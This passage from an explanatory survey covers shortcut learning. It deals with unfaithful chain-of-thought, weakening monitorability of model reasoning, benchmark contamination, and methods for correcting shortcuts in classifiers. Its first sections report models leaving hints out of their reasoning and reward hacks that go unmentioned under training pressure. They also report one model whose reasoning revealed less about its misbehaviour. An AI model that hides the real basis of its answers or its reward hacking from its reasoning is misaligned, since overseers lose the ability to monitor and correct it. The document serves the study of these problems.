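Someone who saw only the answers would almost never have learned about the hint. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from keyword matching, which can't reliably distinguish a passing mention of the hint from an admission that it mattered. In the study's main analysis, a language model judged 69.7% of the reasoning texts to be faithful, while a method based partly on keywords gave 82.6%. Because the two methods gave different rates for the same planted hints, rates from studies with different judges aren't directly comparable.

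Planted hints also reveal little about how often models use shortcuts that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes earlier work that looked for contradictions instead. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show what produced the answers. Asking models to report hints can produce false reports, as in Mehta's experiment.

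### How much reasoning models still write down

Shortcuts are particularly hard to detect from a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Following a hint requires no intermediate steps, so a model can use one without mentioning it.

By late 2026, models could also solve much harder problems without written working. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous maximum was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people detect undesirable behaviour are weakening,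 some faster than expected.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how well models solved problems without written reasoning, and how well they could control the content of their reasoning when instructed to. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell (that is, as the underlying model got better at predicting text), and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and training on text from other models could both increase models' control over their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

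Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less informative as models improve, but they call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still describe its reasoning fully when it does write. OpenAI's tests of Astra provide more direct evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage reporting that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

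Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an experiment on reward hacking, a shortcut in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task as intended. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning text, the share of reward hacks that the text did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solutions with signs of reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to it became 61% less common. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant. The comparison suggests that the pressure made the text less informative, though the run was not part of any released model.

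Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning from which its answer is easier to predict. The method helped in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. But reasoning can make an answer predictable without revealing its cause. If a model chooses B because of a hint and then writes a convincing argument for B, a reader can predict the answer from the argument without learning about the hint.

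### Test questions in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, a form of leakage known as benchmark contamination. Language models train on so much web text that developers can't check it by hand. They usually search it for sequences of words that also occur in the test.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) searched a language model's training data for sequences of eight tokens that also appear in test questions. It found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, but acknowledges that the search misses paraphrases and translations. Suppose a test question reads, "Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" and a web page asks, "Three cartons hold a dozen eggs each. After five crack, what remains?" The problem and answer are the same, but the search would miss the page because the two texts share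 no sequence of eight tokens.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that also uses a language model to recognise rewritten questions. In tests with deliberately altered questions, it found 87.5% of the contaminated samples in one case and 79.1% in another. The developers removed 20,671 samples from the later stages of training. These were about 0.09% of the samples, but they matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. A low contamination rate in the training data can therefore coincide with a much higher rate in the benchmarks.

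*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, a language model, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose the same problem as a benchmark test item in different words. These duplicates were rare in the data, but most test items had at least one. Standard cleaning methods removed few of them.

The effect on a score depends on how many questions leaked. Suppose a model gets 70% of new questions right and every leaked question right. If 6% of the questions leaked, its score is 0.94 × 70% + 0.06 × 100% = 71.8%, so the leak adds only 1.8 points. If 80% leaked, the score is 94%. A paraphrase probably helps less than an exact copy, so 94% is an upper estimate for semantic duplicates.

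Tracing an answer to a training text shows that the model could have learned it there, but not that it did. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduces a tool that searches trillions of tokens for similar wording as well as exact matches. The paper lists 36 possible cases of contamination that only the similarity search flagged, with the results of manual checks. One matching text explains the difference between direct and alternating current. It might give away the answer to a test question, but it's also the kind of text anyone would use to learn the subject.

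To find out whether a model relied on a particular training text, developers would ideally retrain it without the text and compare the answers. This is too expensive for most large models, so developers can instead change the wording or numbers in a question. If accuracy drops on rewritten questions that are no harder, the model probably depended on the original wording. But accuracy may not drop if the model also learned from paraphrases. Testing it on new kinds of problems written after its training data was collected would give better evidence of whether it can solve problems it wasn't trained on.

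## Changing the data, the test and the model

Once developers know that a model relies on a shortcut, they can change the training data or correct the trained model. New data can remove the association that made the shortcut useful, but it may be expensive or impossible to collect. Correcting the model is often cheaper, but requires a precise description of the shortcut. In both cases, developers also need a new test, because the shortcut helped the model pass the old one.

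### Three rounds of data collection

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest example of repairing the data. The team included some of the developers of Trustee, the tool that approximates a black-box model with a decision tree. They built netUnicorn, a platform that runs data-collection experiments on many machines from a short program, and used it to train detectors for brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries a long list of common passwords on a login page.

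The researchers generated all the traffic themselves. Harmless clients logged in to a server with the right password, while an attack tool called Patator guessed passwords. The researchers trained four models, two ensembles of decision trees and two neural networks, on traffic from a campus network in California. They then tested whether the models could detect attacks between machines in three commercial clouds. The models received 84 statistics about each connection, such as packet lengths and waiting times. After each round, the researchers read the Trustee tree and changed how they collected the campus data.

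| Round | Change to data collection | Top feature in the tree | F1 on campus data | F1 in the clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Time-to-live | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | More varied machines | TCP window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | Slower attacks, more and more varied harmless traffic | Average segment size | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

Time-to-live is the counter that drops by one at every router. The campus network has a flat structure, so nearly all the harmless traffic reached the server with the same value. Harmless traffic in the clouds had other values, and the models flagged much of it as an attack. LIME and SHAP also ranked time-to-live first for all 100 connections the researchers checked.

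Using more varied machines removed this cue, but the scores in the cloud environments hardly improved. The new trees relied on the TCP window size in the server's first reply, which tells the client how much data the server can accept. An overloaded server may lower this number, so it could be related to attacks, but the researchers judged that the relationship should be weak. The poor results in the cloud environments supported their judgment.

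For the third round, they made Patator open a new connection for each password, which slowed the attack down. They also increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic, and the balance of the two classes shifted from 88% and 12% of the connections to 60% and 40%. The scores in the clouds rose sharply, but it's unclear which change was responsible. The original experiment took 80 lines of code and the later changes only 10 and 20 more, so making a separate dataset for each change would probably have taken little extra work.

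Scores on campus data fell as scores in the clouds rose, so anyone choosing between the three versions by campus score would have kept the first, which did worst in the clouds.

Beltiukov and colleagues saw no obvious shortcut in the final tree, but say they can't guarantee that none remains. In a further test, with attacks from Hydra instead of Patator, the models' average F1 was only about 0.84. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised it to 0.93. The models had probably learned some traits specific to Patator along with the general pattern of password guessing, though the tree showed no sign of this.

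### What simpler fixes achieved

Collecting new data takes more work than editing existing data, so the researchers compared their approach with four simpler ones. The table gives the range of F1 scores in the clouds across the four models. The last row repeats the results without any extra fix.

| Fix | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data from the original set-up | 0.51–0.57 | 0.67–0.82 | not tested |
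| Random noise in the suspect column | 0.66–0.68 | 0.72–0.83 | not tested |
| Suspect column deleted | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.91 | not tested |
| Synthetic examples to balance the classes | 0.41–0.71 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| None | 0.56–0.66 | 0.61–0.78 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first round, doubling the data made all four models slightly worse. The extra traffic came from the same machines, so time-to-live remained as useful as before.

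Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that the alternatives performed poorly in every round, which is a little too harsh. After the researchers deleted the window size, the two neural networks scored 0.91 and 0.89, close to the results with new data. The tree ensembles reached only 0.58 and 0.63, so deleting a column is unreliable, but it is easy enough to try first. Synthetic examples, which a program makes by interpolating between real ones, did not remove either shortcut, but they did no harm in the third round, when the data was already good.

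### Building a test that exposes the shortcut

The cloud test worked because the cue behind the shortcut differed between the clouds and the campus. Developers who have traced a shortcut to its source can choose such a test deliberately. If the cue comes from a hospital's equipment, they should hold out whole hospitals. If neighbouring sensor readings are nearly identical, as in the water-quality data, they should split by time. A split by date reveals little if the cue stays the same over time, as the house styles did in the fake-news data.

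When no second site is available, developers can still group their test cases by label and shortcut. Two labels and a mark that is either present or absent make four groups. Besides worst-group accuracy, developers can then report average group accuracy, which weights every group equally, however rare it is.

Delzer and Bender show how much ordinary validation accuracy can overstate a network's performance. They trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts. In the training and validation data, the hospital matched the label in 98% of cases. Accuracy was 99.0% on the validation data but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size, and 9.2% in the worst group.

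Another option is to use two test sets that differ only in the suspected feature. Pahde and colleagues tested their medical networks on clean images and on the same images with the artefact added to every class. A timestamp lowered one network's accuracy on images of the digestive tract from 0.97 to 0.62, and extra brightness lowered accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.81 to 0.44. Comparing paired images isolates the feature's effect better than comparing groups of different patients, although the edited images may look artificial.

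Group scores are reliable only if the rare groups contain enough cases. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To measure an accuracy of 80% to within 10 percentage points, developers need about 60 images in that group. If the whole collection contains fewer, they should probably find more before they try to correct the model.

A test also becomes less informative each time developers use it to guide a repair. Suppose they find a hospital tag, correct the model and check it on images with and without the tag. A good result shows that this tag no longer matters, but the model may still rely on other shortcuts. If they keep adjusting the model until it does well at a second hospital, it may suit only those two hospitals. They therefore need a fresh test after each repair, ideally with data from a site that did not influence earlier decisions. The netUnicorn researchers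 used the same clouds in all three rounds, so their final scores on those clouds may be slightly optimistic. The attacks from Hydra were new in one respect, and they revealed a weakness that the cloud test had missed.

### Penalising the wrong reason

When new data is out of reach, developers can change the training procedure so that relying on the shortcut has a cost. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the parts of each input that should not matter. Training then minimises this sum, called the loss:

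loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers, where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises the model for relying on features marked as irrelevant. Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the model's log probabilities are to that feature. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

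The lung model from the earlier example is linear and adds 4 points for a clinic's mark. The gradient of its score with respect to the mark is 4, so a penalty on the squared gradient would be λ₁ × 16 for each marked example. Halving the weight to 2 would cut the penalty to λ₁ × 4. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting weight from the mark to cloudiness and fever, as long as this doesn't cause too many wrong answers.

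Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with grey corner patches like those described earlier. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the patches marked as irrelevant, the network scored 96% on the test images, matching a network trained on digits without patches.

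The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is difficult to choose. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, but this favours a weak penalty or none if the validation data contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the loss terms for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equally large. If the penalty is far too strong, the model fails to learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance.

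Marking the inputs takes time, but marking a fraction of them can be enough. In a simple test with coloured squares, the researchers had to mark about 5% of the training images to change which rule the network learned. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 marked images (0.2%) were enough. The method is much less useful for blur or brightness, because marking them means marking the whole image.

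### Projecting out a concept direction

A property without a location may still have a direction in the network's internal activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use such directions in a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version inserts one extra step between two layers of the trained network:

a′ = a − (v · a − v · z) v

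The vector a contains the activations for an image, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the activations for images without the artefact. The step replaces the component of a along v with the component of z along v, and leaves the part of a at right angles to v unchanged.

For example, an image with activations (2, 5) scores 5.2 along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), while clean images with average activations of (1, 2) have an average score of 2.2. The step subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the image's activations and leaves (0.2, 2.6), which also scores 2.2. Later layers can no longer use this direction to detect the artefact.

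The step assumes that the network stores everything else at right angles to v. If a sign of disease also raises the score along v, the projection causes what researchers call collateral damage: it removes part of that evidence too, even from images without the artefact.

The augmentative version of ClArC instead adds the artefact to images of other classes, or to their activations, and continues training the model so that the artefact stops indicating a class. Anders and colleagues point out that adding an artefact is often easier than removing one. An opaque watermark, for example, destroys the part of the image it covers.

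A later variant, RR-ClArC, continues training with an added penalty, the square of ∇f(a) · v, which measures how sensitive the output f is to a small step from a along the concept direction v.

Pahde and colleagues compared several of these corrections in the third step of Reveal2Revise, after finding and modelling the shortcut and before retesting the network. Each cell of the table gives a ResNet50's accuracy on clean images, then its accuracy when every image contains the planted artefact.

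| Correction | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | not tested |
| Penalty on the direction (RR-ClArC) | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Projection of every image | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Projection of suspected images only | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

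The penalty on the direction worked best on all three datasets and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Projecting every image made the corrected network less accurate on digestive images without the timestamp than on those with it. Projecting only the images in which the direction indicated an artefact avoided this problem.

The researchers had planted these artefacts, so they knew exactly which images contained them. A developer who has just found a shortcut usually has only incomplete labels for which examples contain it.

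### How the corrections compare

Delzer and Bender tested corrections under harder conditions in their 2026 reproducibility study. They used five image datasets, each with one shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond hair or not | Gender |
| Tumour in tissue or not | Colour cast of the hospital |
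| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each dataset except the follicle dataset, which had only one, for a total of nine. Each of the eight artificial versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest groups, where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

They applied five corrections to the same biased networks. Projection and RR-ClArC use concept directions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual images that flip the network's decision. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then checks whether the true class has changed as well. If a watermark has become bolder but the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the new image to the training data with the label "not smiling". This provides counterexamples that the dataset lacks.

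The remaining two corrections use no explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The next table shows the study's results with the correct group labels, averaged over the nine versions.

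| Correction | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. Its one clear failure was on a version of the tumour data, where it left the average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because only an expert could judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic.

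They conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better. The results support this under the study's conditions, but the comparison was not entirely even. The teacher for CFKD was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer with this problem would not have. A human expert could replace it but would have to judge thousands of images. DFR normally uses fresh data for its last step, but here it had to reuse images from the original training set. Bender also helped to invent CFKD. These points don't make the results wrong, but the ranking might be different for someone with a few hundred real counterexamples.

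### Too few counterexamples

The study is most useful for showing what happens when counterexamples are scarce. With 8 images in each group, DFR had 32 to learn from. In most cases, the biased network had memorised these images during its first training and already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no errors for DFR to correct.

The follicle data had at least 93 training images in every group, and the network had not memorised them. DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for CFKD. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that simple retraining on balanced groups can work nearly as well as CFKD when there are enough counterexamples.

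Having so few images that contradict the shortcut also makes it hard to choose between corrected models. In the versions with two rare groups, the validation set had only four such images. Suppose a developer tries 50 settings, and each resulting model guesses on those four images. Each model has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (15/16)⁵⁰, or 96%. The developer would probably pick a model that was lucky. Delzer and Bender saw signs of this problem. For one version of the hair data, applying projection after the first layer gave the best results on the validation images, but applying it at layer 6 gave the best results on the test images.

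Most of the corrections also require a group label for each image. The researchers tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. This worked well for background brightness but failed completely for gender. In one version of the smile data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. Such errors can make a correction harmful. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with the correct labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was worse than no correction.

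DFR and Group DRO need images from every group, so they can't work if there are no counterexamples. ClArC needs at least one class in which some images have the artefact and others don't. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which CFKD still helped when the shortcut matched the label perfectly. But the teacher then has to supply the missing information by giving the right answer for combinations that never occurred in the data.

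### When the model switches to another shortcut

A correction can stop a model from using one shortcut but leave it relying on another that is equally bad. For example, the lung data might also contain a clinic code that always matches the mark. If the developers penalise only the mark, training can move the whole weight of 4 from the mark to the code. The penalty then drops to zero and the explanation no longer shows the mark, but the predictions stay the same.

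Ross and colleagues demonstrated such a switch with their coloured squares. Two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, all four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned the rule about the corners. When the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the rule about the top middle. When they penalised reliance on both, it did no better than guessing.

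They turned this behaviour into a search method called "find-another-explanation". It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network and repeats. An expert can then choose from a series of models that solve the task in different ways. With the grey patches, a single repetition restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without them, although nobody had marked the patches by hand. In the last repetition, however, some networks began to use the patches again, because the method had by then penalised the use of so much of the digits.

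Such a series is useful only if one of the models relies on valid evidence. If every good rule in the data is a shortcut, developers will move from one shortcut to the next, as the netUnicorn researchers did when window size replaced time-to-live. They noticed the problem because scores on cloud data had barely improved. Accuracy on campus data did not reveal it, since it was still nearly perfect.

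### When only the explanation changes

An attribution penalty trains a model to produce better explanations, but the model's behaviour may not improve. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate a model to make its attribution maps show almost anything without changing its predictions. They conclude that adding explanations to the loss can't guarantee a real correction.

This could happen without any manipulation. Suppose a network adds 4 points whenever the corner of an X-ray is darker than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Corners with a real mark have a darkness of 0.9, and unmarked corners have a darkness of 0. A tiny change from either value doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero for every image. But pasting a mark into an unmarked image still adds 4 points. Real networks respond more smoothly, but training could push them towards a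 step like this, because it keeps the shortcut and avoids the penalty.

Checking only the heatmaps can also make an effective correction look as if it did nothing. In the experiments by Pahde and colleagues, the penalty on marked pixels raised accuracy on skin images with the black circle from 0.28 to 0.51, but the share of relevance on the circle only fell from 0.55 to 0.53.

Developers should therefore judge a correction by inserting and removing the artefact in images not used in training, and by testing the model at a new site. If they also inspect explanations, they should use a different explanation method from the one in the loss, because training has already optimised that method's explanations to look right.
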